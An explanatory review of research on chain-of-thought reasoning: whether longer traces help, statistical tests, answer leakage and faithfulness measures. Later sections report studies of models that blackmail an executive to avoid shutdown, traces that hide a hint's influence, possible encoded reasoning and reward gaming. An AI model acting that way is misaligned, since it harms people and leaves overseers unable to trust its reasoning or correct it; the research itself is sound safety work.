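In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) examined whether longer traces help because of what they contain or because extra tokens give a model more computation before it answers. They sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions. They then paired traces from the same model that followed the same plan, with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other, without rewriting either.

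The researchers masked the numbers in the traces, and a Qwen model judged whether two traces had the same plan. For the school word problems in GSM8K, the traces also had to have the same calculation graph, ignoring values. The competition problems in MATH-500 have no such simple graphs, so the Qwen model alone decided. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged 6,065 of the MATH-500 pairs, including every pair with one right and one wrong answer.

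Before this pairing, longer traces tended to be less accurate. For Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode on, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252. Wang and Reid report that this association falls to about zero once the plan is fixed. The next table gives the accuracy of longer traces minus that of shorter ones on MATH-500, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Models | Pairs chosen by the Qwen judge | Pairs chosen by Claude Opus 4.8 |
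|---|---|---|
| 5 DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| 13 other reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| 5 models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

(The Opus column includes one more model in the middle row.)

The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models are an exception, and one of them also gained 4.6 points from longer traces on GSM8K. Other developers' models with the same base, teacher and training recipe showed no gain, so Wang and Reid attribute the gain to the specific weights DeepSeek released. Longer traces on GSM8K also helped Mistral-7B, which has no reasoning training, by 7.9 points and Qwen3-0.6B with reasoning switched off by 4.6.

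Wang and Reid describe their findings as independent of the judge. That is fair for the reasoning models, but the result for models without reasoning training went from no effect to a loss when the judge changed.

Both traces in a pair share a question as well as a plan, so the correlation could have disappeared because either was held fixed. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, fixed only the question. They sampled 16 traces per question from ten models and subtracted each question's average from both length and correctness. Shorter traces were still more accurate for most models. The two studies used different models and problems, but together they suggest that the plan matters too.

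Abandoned attempts may be the reason. Feng and colleagues found that the share of steps in abandoned attempts predicted wrong answers better than their other measures did, and these attempts also make a trace longer. Two traces that commit to the same plan probably differ less in that share.

Two traces that follow the same plan can still differ in other ways. Wang and Reid had a model label what the longer trace in each pair added, without being told which answer was right. Restating and elaborating were no more common when the longer trace was right than when it was wrong. Checks were more common when it was right, both for the DeepSeek models and for the other reasoning models. A check is new reasoning, so these pairs can't isolate the effect of wording.

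### Rewriting the traces

To control content more tightly, Wang and Reid took traces from four models on eight benchmarks. Either the original model or a stronger one, Qwen3-32B, wrote a brief and a verbose version of each trace. The original model then read the question and one version with the numbers masked, and completed the sentence "The answer is".

The researchers used two validators to check that a rewrite kept the reasoning. One was a small statistical classifier that drew on the calculation graph and worked only on mathematics problems. The other was the Qwen judge. The choice of validator changed the measured benefit of verbosity on GSM8K:

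| Model | Classifier | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | +6.9 points | +2.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | +5.3 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +2.1 | −1.9 |

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, both results were statistically significant but in opposite directions. The validators had selected different rewrites. Among GSM8K rewrites by Qwen3-32B, the classifier accepted 28.8% of the brief versions and 12.9% of the verbose ones. The classifier used the length of the rewrite as one of its six inputs, so its rule for "same reasoning" depended on the property being tested. The judge generally accepted more of the verbose versions than of the brief ones. Among rewrites that both validators accepted, the effect was typically about half as large.

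Across all benchmarks, 25 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark favoured verbose versions under at least one validator. This criterion is easy to meet, because 20 of the combinations had two chances to meet it. If every result were equally likely to be positive or negative, we would expect between 16 and 21 combinations to meet it, depending on how closely the validators agreed. Individual results with intervals that exclude zero are better evidence, and outside mathematics some of these favour verbose versions while others go against them. On a task about tracking coin flips, verbose versions helped Qwen3-32B by 16.4 points and hurt Qwen3-30B-A3B by 20.6.

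Extra length alone had little effect on accuracy. In a separate experiment on GSM8K, Wang and Reid padded brief traces with fluent but irrelevant text. The padding changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points across six models. Traces of about the same length that contained real reasoning gave higher accuracy than the padded ones on all six, by 2.1 to 24.7 points.

Wang and Reid conclude that content contributes most and that good prose adds a little. However, some of the benefit of verbosity in their main experiment may come from the masking, because a brief trace with its numbers hidden is nearly all blanks, while a verbose one still explains what each number stood for. When they masked numbers more aggressively, the benefit typically became 3.24 times as large.

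### Does wording matter once content is fixed?

Let C be a trace's content label and W some feature of its wording, such as length. If wording makes no difference once content is fixed, then

P(Y = 1 | C, W) = P(Y = 1 | C).

Statisticians call this conditional independence, and some measures of faithfulness use the same idea. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, study a way of testing it by shuffling within groups. Applied to the length of traces for one question, it works like this:

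1. Put traces with the same content label in a group.
2. Measure how much accuracy differs between long and short traces within the groups.
3. Shuffle the lengths among the traces in each group, leave the answers where they are, and measure the difference again.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

Suppose we have a long and a short trace with the same content for each of 100 questions. In 88 pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong, so shuffling them changes nothing. In the other 12, the long trace is right 10 times and the short one twice. If length made no difference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur 3.9% of the time, so we would reject independence at the 5% level.

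A group with only one trace adds nothing, because there is nothing to shuffle. Kim and colleagues prove that this is a limit on every such test, not just on shuffling. Suppose a test keeps false alarms below a rate α whenever conditional independence holds. With n traces, its power is at most

αρ + (1 − ρ) + n(n − 1)/J,

where J is any whole number from n(n − 1) upwards and ρ is the chance that J traces would all have different content labels. If even a million traces would almost certainly all have different labels, a test on 100 traces with α at 5% would detect a real effect at most about 6% of the time.

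Shah and Peters had already proved a stricter result for continuous variables in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018). They showed that, without further assumptions, a valid test has no power against any alternative. The limit is less severe if the false-alarm rate only has to approach α for each distribution separately as the sample grows. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) constructs a test of this kind with some power against every alternative, but also proves that every test of this kind almost entirely misses some real dependence.

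We therefore have to group traces that are similar but not identical, which changes the hypothesis. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) point out in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* that shuffling within groups tests independence given the group, not given the exact content. The two hypotheses are close only if the traces in a group have similar chances of being right or similar distributions of length. Finer groups reduce false alarms, while coarser ones usually give more power. Kim and colleagues show that collecting more data can make false alarms worse, because a test on a large sample can detect small differences within a group that it would miss on a small sample.

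Chen and colleagues find that groups of two are enough to get close to the best possible power under certain smoothness conditions. In their method, the analyst can look at the content when forming groups, but not at the two variables under test. For traces, that means hiding correctness and length from the judge as far as possible.

If the test rejects the null hypothesis, wording may matter, or the groups may be too coarse. In the example with plans A and B, someone who treated all 200 traces as having the same content would conclude that length matters, when the cause is the plan. A p-value can't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing the size of the effect within finer groups helps. If the effect shrinks towards zero with a narrow confidence interval, that suggests the original groups were too coarse. If the interval only becomes wider, the finer groups contain too few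 repeats to tell.

Failing to reject is also ambiguous, since the sample may be too small or wording may help in some groups and hurt in others.

Changing the wording of a reasoning trace can add evidence, but the change has to preserve the content. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that removing all natural language from traces lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Those traces kept their numbers and the stated answer, whereas Wang and Reid masked both and found that prose helps. Prose may help only when a model can't read off the numbers.

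### When the answer leaks into the trace

Traces often state their answers, so a test meant to measure reasoning may just measure the answer. Grouping traces by their graphs, with values included, has this problem because the last value in the graph is usually the answer. Masking the values removes the problem but also hides arithmetic mistakes.

In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested how much detectors of wrong responses depend on the final answer. They used five models, four benchmarks and ten sampled traces per question. One test, FORCE, replaces every final answer with the correct one and leaves the rest of the trace unchanged. The other, REMOVE, deletes the steps that state the answer. In both tests, each response keeps its original label of correct or incorrect, so the detector still has to find the responses that were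 wrong before the edit.

They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector finds a random wrong response more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing gives 50%. These are the results for Gemma-3-27B:

| Detector | GPQA-Diamond, FORCE | GPQA-Diamond, REMOVE | MATH-500, FORCE | MATH-500, REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition of answers | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Score based on semantic entropy | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
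| RACE, which combines agreement between traces with other signals | 24.3% | 59.0% | 36.9% | 70.0% |
| TRACT, the researchers' own detector | 73.9% | 73.9% | 79.7% | 79.6% |

Counting repeated answers can't work under FORCE because all the answers are the same. RACE did worse than guessing under FORCE, meaning it tended to score right responses as more suspicious than wrong ones. One of RACE's signals is whether the reasoning fits the answer, and FORCE deliberately breaks that fit in wrong responses, so this poor result doesn't prove that RACE ignores the reasoning.

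TRACT uses simple features such as hedging words, step lengths and vocabulary shared between traces. It is stable partly by design, because it deletes answer announcements before computing any features. Some answers may still get through. If a trace ends with "24 − 6 = 18" and then "Final Answer: 18", the 18 in the calculation remains, and TRACT compares the words in the last steps of different traces. Zollicoffer and colleagues say that passing both tests doesn't show that a detector checks the logic. Responses are also marked by their final answers, so a false positive counts as a good response throughout.

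The result can depend heavily on how researchers remove the answer. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) gave models logic puzzles that have no solution and compared traces that wrongly claimed a solution with traces that correctly denied one. After they excluded all features related to the answer, the pattern of steps still separated the two kinds of trace, with an AUC of 80% to 91% for three models. When they used only the sentences before the answer, the AUC was 51% to 57%. Most of the apparent signal about reasoning therefore appeared only after the model had begun to give its answer.

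Leakage also affects experiments that alter steps. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, corrupted the last third of worked solutions and had a small Qwen model read them. The model's accuracy fell by 76 points when the solutions ended with an answer line, and by 4 points when Garcia removed that line.

A leak can also hide an effect. When Wang and Reid left the numbers visible, 60% to 80% of the rewrites contained the correct answer. In 29 of 32 comparisons, verbosity helped more when the answer was absent, because a model that can copy the answer scores well whether the rewrite is verbose or concise.

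The safest approach is to cut each trace before it first states its answer. For competition problems, *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) locates the correct answer by searching the trace for the number, and for other tasks it uses a judge model. A test that includes wrong responses must also cut those before their own answers, or the cut will reveal which responses were right. Automatic detection is imperfect, with F1 scores of 0.82 on mathematics, 0.75 on science and 0.70 on law-school admission questions in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026).

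### Resampling whole questions

Multiple traces sampled from the same question are not independent evidence about other questions. If a question is easy, most of its traces will be right whatever their length or plan. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that pooling all the answers as if they were independent gives the wrong standard error. On a reading test with several questions per passage, accounting for the connection between questions about the same passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large.

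The design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) sets out, shows how much information is lost. With m traces per question and a correlation of r between the results for the same question, it is

1 + r(m − 1).

With 16 traces for each of 100 questions and a within-question correlation r of 0.5, the design effect is 8.5, so the 1,600 traces estimate average accuracy only about as precisely as 188 independent ones would. Comparing traces within the same question usually loses less precision, because the question's difficulty affects all the traces being compared. But the effect of length or plan can still vary from one question to the next.

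A bootstrap that resamples whole questions accounts for this. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes one. With 100 questions, the bootstrap draws 100 at random, with replacement, and takes all the traces for each. It recomputes the difference and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is a 95% confidence interval. Wang and Reid used this method with 10,000 repetitions for their same-plan pairs.

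A test that groups results by question still needs enough questions. *GYROval* gives a usual minimum of about 50 independent groups for one common method. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard confidence intervals, including those that account for grouping, are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points.

With a fixed budget, sampling more traces per question makes it easier to find two with the same content, but it leaves fewer questions and so makes the result less general. Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing to a comparison within questions, and Feng and colleagues exclude them. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length was related to accuracy mainly on questions that the model could solve some of the time. A result from those questions should not be extended to questions the model always or never solves.

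### Trying several levels

Someone who tests seven levels of abstraction at the 5% level and reports the best result has up to a 30% chance of a false alarm if the tests are independent. The levels overlap, so the real figure is probably lower, but still above 5%.

Holm's method corrects for this. With seven tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/7, or about 0.007, the next smallest at most 0.05/6, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. *evalci* applies either correction to every comparison the user runs, including those left out of the final report.

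Neither method helps if someone adjusts the grouping rule until the groups differ in accuracy, because there is then no fixed number of tests to correct for. Developing the rule on some questions and testing it on others avoids this problem but leaves fewer questions for the test.

### Fixing the level before seeing the results

1. Write down the claim, including the property of the trace and what has to stay fixed. "Short traces are more often right" needs no grouping by plan, but "writing the same argument briefly makes the answer more often right" needs groups fine enough to separate different arguments.
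2. Choose the coarsest level that still separates traces the claim treats as different.
3. Write a rule for borderline cases. The annotation guide in *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) is a useful model. Two traces count as the same if they share their key claims and logical path, whatever the wording or language. A missing or merged step makes them partially different. Annotators ignore correctness, work independently and choose the more different label when in doubt.
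4. Cut or mask the answers, and hide correctness from the judge. Hide the property under test as well where possible. If it is length, which is hard to hide, check whether the judge accepts long and short traces equally often.
5. Try the rule on questions that will not be in the test. Count how many traces share a group with another trace for the same question, and compare the judge's labels with human ones. If repeats are rare, sample more traces per question or use a coarser level and narrow the claim to match. Use the judge's error rate to set the sample size.
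6. Fix the main level, the measure of the difference and the correction for any other levels. Then run the test, resampling by question, and report the result at the main level even if another level gives a smaller p-value.

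## Testing whether the answer depends on the trace

A trace can accompany a right answer without helping to produce it. Comparing unedited traces can't rule this out, because whatever led the model to write a particular trace may also have led it to the right answer. We get better evidence by editing the trace, keeping the question the same, and asking for the answer again. We can then tell from the final answer whether the edit mattered, without judging the reasoning.

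In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues changed the trace in four ways, and many later tests build on this work. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 traces per question. The traces averaged four sentences, far shorter than those of current reasoning models.

### Cutting the trace short

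Response A to the rolls problem reads, "4 trays of 6 rolls make 4 × 6 = 24. After the sale, 24 − 9 = 15 remain." Suppose we cut the response after the first sentence and make the model answer immediately. If the model still gives 15, it didn't need to write out the subtraction. If it gives 15 with no trace, it didn't need to write out either step.

Lanham and colleagues cut each trace after every sentence and recorded how often the model's answer matched its answer after the full trace. Their truncation score is roughly the share of answers that differed from the full-trace answer, averaged over all the cuts, so 0 means that cutting never changed an answer. The error score in the last column is calculated the same way for the next test.

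| Questions | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Truncation score | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
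| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The full trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% on the last three sets.

When the trace is cut short, an unchanged answer shows that the model could give it without the missing text. Some answers match by chance, since a blind guess among four options agrees with the final answer a quarter of the time. A changed answer suggests that the model needed the rest of the trace, although the abrupt stop may also have disrupted the model.

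A trace can change a model's answers without improving accuracy much. On LogiQA, the trace often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only 1 percentage point, so it must have turned right answers into wrong ones almost as often as the reverse.

Dependence on the trace also varied with model size. On seven of the eight sets, writing a trace changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of a 175-billion-parameter model. In a separate test on addition, traces changed the answer less often for larger models and for easier sums. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a more capable model can often predict the answer before it writes anything.

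### Inserting an error

For this test, another model rewrote one sentence of the trace so that it contained a mistake, and the original model continued from there. If we change 4 × 6 = 24 to 4 × 6 = 26 in the rolls problem, the model might continue in three ways:

- It writes "26 − 9 = 17" and answers 17.
- It writes "Wait, 4 × 6 is 24, so 15 remain" and answers 15.
- It writes "26 − 9 = 15" and answers 15.

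Only the first continuation changes the answer. The model that corrected the mistake clearly used the trace and the model that wrote "26 − 9 = 15" ignored it, but both answered 15, so telling them apart requires reading the continuations. This matters more for reasoning models because they often check their own work.

A changed answer can have other causes. The inserted sentence may read so oddly that it confuses the model. Or the model may just copy an answer from the altered text, as in Garcia's experiment, where most of the effect of corrupting a solution came from the line that stated the answer.

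In one example from Lanham and colleagues, 30% of a population own at least one TV, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model had to find the percentage of the whole population who own at least four, which is 7.2%. With 24% changed to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%. The altered step affected the answer, but nothing in the reasoning justifies 4.67%.

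The error score is higher than the truncation score on every set of questions. This may be because models follow steps they don't need. A model that gives 15 with no trace may still give 17 if its trace contains 26. Chance may also explain part of the difference, because the model wrote a new continuation after each error, which alone can change the answer. A fair control would let the model continue from the same point with the original sentence in place.

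### Rewording the trace or replacing it with filler

A model might encode useful information in its choice of words, where no reader would notice it. To test this, Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the beginning of each trace without seeing the question, and then had the original model finish the trace. They reworded only the beginning because the last steps nearly always state the answer, which a paraphrase would preserve.

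Accuracy after paraphrasing stayed almost the same on nearly every set, which is evidence against encoded information. But accuracy would also stay the same if the model ignored the trace, so the result is stronger evidence on sets like AQuA, where the answer clearly depends on the trace. A drop in accuracy would also have been ambiguous, because rewording can lose content. In one published example, the paraphrase omits "only" from the claim that light and sound have only one thing in common, that both are waves. It also omits the sentence that picks an option.

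The filler test replaced the whole trace with dots, ranging in number from zero to the length of the longest trace sampled for that question. Accuracy didn't rise on any set and fell slightly on some. This suggests that the trace doesn't help merely by giving the model more computation before it answers.

But the model had probably seen few such strings of dots in training and may not have known how to use them. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) cites work in which meaningless strings gave much of the benefit of a trace on some tasks. The iGSM experiments also showed that models trained on scrambled traces can use text that no reader could follow.

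### When the answer stops changing

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, applied truncation to newer models with much longer traces. They closed the trace after each sentence and made the model answer, which let them track how its answer changed.

For Qwen3-4B, they report that the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. These averages combine very different tasks:

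| Task | Answer never changed | Answer never changed, ignoring brief flips |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7% | 98.8% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 67.0% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 63.0% |
| Mathematics with numeric answers | 19.4% | 23.5% |

"Decide early" fairly describes choosing a tool but not mathematics, where the answer changed in about four-fifths of queries. For the search-query figures, Datta and colleagues treated two queries as the same answer if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. Two queries can meet that threshold even if they differ in a name or number.

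The text after the model last changes its answer can still be useful. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer alone, but it would have changed the answer if there had been a mistake. Datta and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a simple classifier on the model's internal states to predict when the model could stop. On multiple-choice and numeric questions, stopping early saved about 500 tokens per query and reduced accuracy by less than 2%, so the later text seldom corrected a wrong answer, at least on these questions. On three harder benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, the models still wrote roughly a third to two-thirds of their reasoning after the last change.

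### Causal importance and sufficiency

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) distinguishes whether the model needed the trace (causal importance) from whether a reader could use it (sufficiency), and expresses both as conditional independence. Causal importance is low if the answer is independent of the trace given the question, and sufficiency is high if the answer is independent of the question given the trace.

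To measure causal importance, they cut a trace of T tokens after each token k and find p_k, the probability that the model now gives the answer it gave after the full trace. The score is

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(Bernoulli(p_k) ‖ Bernoulli(p_T)), summed over k from 1 to T.

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 if they are the same and at most 1 when measured in bits.

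Suppose a trace has 100 tokens. The model gives its eventual answer with a probability of 25% after each of the first 80 tokens, and is certain of it from then on. The divergence between 25% and certainty is 0.55 bits, so CIR is 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44. If the model were certain after 10 tokens, CIR would be about 0.05.

Trace length also affects the score. If the model added 100 tokens of checking to the first trace, CIR would halve to 0.22, even though the model would rely on the original calculation just as much.

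CIR compares a trace only with shortened versions of itself, so a model with a CIR of 0 might still give a different answer if someone inserted an error into the trace. Yu and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that a CIR of 0 means the answer depends only on the question.

For sufficiency, they delete the answer from the trace wherever it appears and give the remaining text, t′, to a second model, GPT-4o-mini. That model answers once with the question q and once without it:

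SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise.

The earlier trace that leaves out how many rolls the baker sold should score 0. A low score is more informative than a high one because the two answers only have to match for a trace to score 1. The trace can still leave out steps or lead clearly to a wrong answer.

Yu and colleagues measured both scores before and after RLVR on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically graded puzzles and problems. Their main model was Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned but with no previous RLVR. Causal importance (CIR) fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so cutting the trace made almost no difference to the answer.

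The results show that RLVR can raise accuracy without making the model rely on its trace. They don't show that RLVR generally makes traces less important, since about half the tasks showed no fall. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller accuracy gains.

This is probably because the model can learn many of these tasks without a trace. Yu and colleagues trained it again with the same set-up but made it answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the model trained with traces was on average 5 points less accurate than the one trained without them, while on the other tasks it was 18 points more accurate.

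They then tried two remedies. For the first, they took eight tasks with scores near zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write traces as if teaching a student. Qwen2.5-3B learned to imitate these traces, without seeing the final answers, before it went through RLVR. These are the approximate scores at the end:

| Example traces | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
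| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% with no examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The examples probably taught the model how to solve the tasks as well as how to write about them.

The other remedy needs no example traces. It adds one of the scores to the reward for a correct answer:

reward = answer reward + α × SR, or reward = answer reward + β × CIR.

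Setting α or β to 1 improved both scores and left accuracy about the same as with ordinary RLVR. Rewarding one score usually raised the other too. The extra reward didn't reliably help on tasks where the model got almost no answers right at the start.

A model could exploit either reward. It could raise sufficiency by copying the question into its trace, so Yu and colleagues also measured sufficiency with restatements of the question removed, and this stricter score rose too. It could raise causal importance by learning to answer badly when its trace is cut short. That is less likely to be the whole explanation because sufficiency, which a second model measures, also rose. Still, either score is weaker evidence once the model has been trained to raise it.

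### Deleting a step that comes back

Suppose we delete "4 trays of 6 rolls make 4 × 6 = 24" and let the model continue. It may restate the calculation as "With six rolls on each of four trays, there are 24" and still answer 15. If we check only for the deleted words, we will count the step as absent and conclude that it hardly matters.

Imagine that the model answers correctly 95% of the time with the sentence in place. We delete the sentence and sample 100 continuations. In 60, the next sentence restates the calculation, and 57 of these end correctly. In another 30, the calculation returns later, and 29 end correctly. In the last 10 it never returns, and only 3 end correctly. The measured importance of the step depends on which continuations we count:

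| When the step counts as absent | Continuations | Correct answers | Fall from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original words are missing | 100 | 89% | 6 points |
| The next sentence has a different meaning | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| No later sentence has the same meaning | 10 | 30% | 65 points |

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, developed a method to deal with this. They replace a sentence S by sampling a new continuation from that point, many times over. If T_i is the new sentence at position i, their basic measure of importance is

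D_KL[p(A′ | T_i ≉ S) ‖ p(A)].

Here p(A) is the distribution of answers with S in place, and p(A′ | …) is the distribution after replacement, counting only cases where T_i means something different. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far the answers have moved. The stricter measure requires every later sentence to differ from S as well:

D_KL[p(A′ | T_j ≉ S for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)].

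They also count how many rounds of resampling it takes before the content stays away, which they call its resilience.

In their main test case, an ethical decision, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers took traces from four reasoning models that ended in blackmail and resampled each sentence 100 times. All types of sentence seemed about equally important by the basic measure, but sentences that formed a plan seemed more important than the rest by the stricter one. Statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds and had almost no effect on the decision, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003.

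The strict measure has two weaknesses. Continuations in which a step never returns may be unusual in other ways. In the rolls example, the model may have misread the problem in those 10 cases, which could explain both the missing step and the wrong answers. The method also needs a rule for deciding when two steps have the same meaning. Macar and colleagues compared embeddings and used the median similarity as the cut-off. That may be good enough for recognising a plan to threaten someone, but 4 × 6 = 24 and 4 × 6 = 26 can easily have embeddings similar enough to count as the same step.

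Resampling also shows how much unnatural text can distort a test. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar thoughts into traces about blackmail. Some sentences were handwritten, and others were resampled, meaning the model itself had produced them at that point in the trace. The model continued as if the sentence had not been inserted after 24.5% of the handwritten sentences but only 11.4% of the resampled ones. Handwritten sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail, while some kinds of resampled sentence eliminated it.

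An experiment that relies on handwritten edits can underestimate how much a trace matters. Resampled sentences sound natural, and they may also have the advantage of referring to details of the model's plan that a generic sentence leaves out.

### Hints that the trace doesn't mention

Researchers can also change the prompt instead of the trace and check whether the trace shows the effect. In April 2025, Anthropic reported tests in which it added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. If the model used the hint to reach its answer, its trace should show this.

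Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. When the prompt told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer, or gave a similarly troubling hint, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Training on hard mathematics and coding problems with outcome rewards raised the disclosure rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

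These rates are hard to measure exactly. A model may give a different answer when asked the same question again, so some answers that seem to follow a hint match it only by chance. Someone also has to decide whether a passing mention counts as admitting that the hint mattered. Anthropic points out that its questions were easy enough for the models to answer without writing a trace. On harder tasks, a model might have to reveal what it relied on.

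OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes related tests in which a second model read Astra's traces and judged whether a change to the prompt had influenced the answer. Astra's traces were less revealing overall than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because they were shorter and sometimes empty. In two settings, they were less revealing even in comparisons of long traces of similar length. The change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in the traces seemed independent of it. One of these settings used health questions that came with a patient's opinion. There, Astra's final replies acknowledged the opinion's influence more often than Sol's did, so users could more often learn of it without reading the trace.

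Macar and colleagues found that a model that follows a hint without mentioning it has not necessarily chosen its answer first and written the trace for show. They took 40 exam questions where a hint made a small DeepSeek model more likely to choose a wrong option, and picked one trace per question that followed the hint without mentioning it. They pasted the beginning of each trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 completions, then repeated this with one more sentence of the trace each time.

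The model chose the hinted option more often when given more of the trace, and the rise was usually gradual. The word "Wait", which often signals that a model is reconsidering, was 30% less common in traces written with a hint. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to go back over a step. Those traces helped cause the answer, so they would pass a test of causal importance, but they were unfaithful because they didn't mention the hint.

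### Text or internal states?

Between one piece of text and the next, a model computes large sets of numbers, its internal states. Researchers disagree about whether the reasoning lies mainly in these states or in the text. Wang compares three hypotheses:

- The text does most of the work, so changing a step should change the answer.
- The internal states do most of the work, so the model may settle on an answer before writing it, and changing the states should affect the result even if the text is missing or misleading.
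- Extra computation does most of the work, so other ways of spending the same amount should help about as much.

Wang favours the default assumption that reasoning happens in a model's internal states. Some of the evidence comes from classifiers that can use these states to predict whether the model's answer will be right before the model writes it. In other experiments, researchers improved a model's reasoning by adjusting a few internal features, without asking for a trace. Unfaithful traces and early answers also fit this view.

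None of this evidence is decisive. A classifier can detect information that the model never uses, and Wang acknowledges that many of the experiments didn't hold the amount of computation fixed. The hypotheses also overlap, because once a model has written "24", that number becomes input to everything that follows. The text can therefore be an essential part of a calculation even though every operation happens inside the model.

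The main argument for traces is that they remain informative when a task can't be done without them. A standard model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence before it produces the next token. Writing down intermediate results lets it carry out more. Wang accepts that the text can matter most when a task forces the model to make its steps explicit. OpenAI's tests of Astra also support this argument. When Astra needed to reason to complete a task, it didn't seem able to hide that reasoning in text about something else.

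We can test whether the answer depends on the trace by making the model answer immediately, without one. If it does nearly as well, the trace is weak evidence of how it reached the answer. If it fails, the trace probably contains some of the reasoning behind the answer, though perhaps not all of it. Yu and colleagues apply this idea to whole tasks by comparing training with and without traces.

The result holds only for the model tested, because a stronger model may not need the trace. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggest that Astra may manage tasks about ten times as long without a trace as OpenAI's earlier models could. Task length here is the time a person would take.

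Reasoning outside the text can sometimes be read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) studies small models that replace the written trace with six internal states, each fed back to the model as input. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answers without any of these states, while models with written traces needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning. On arithmetic problems, where the states did matter, the researchers could decode a correct solution from them 65% to 93% of the time when the model answered correctly.

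That is encouraging, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe were looking for solutions they already had, in models that had learned from written solutions of the same kind. A large model that developed its own internal methods could be much harder to read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a way to find and verify a trace without a known solution, but it worked for most right answers and only a minority of wrong ones, which are the answers that most need explaining.

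### Architectures that do more outside the text

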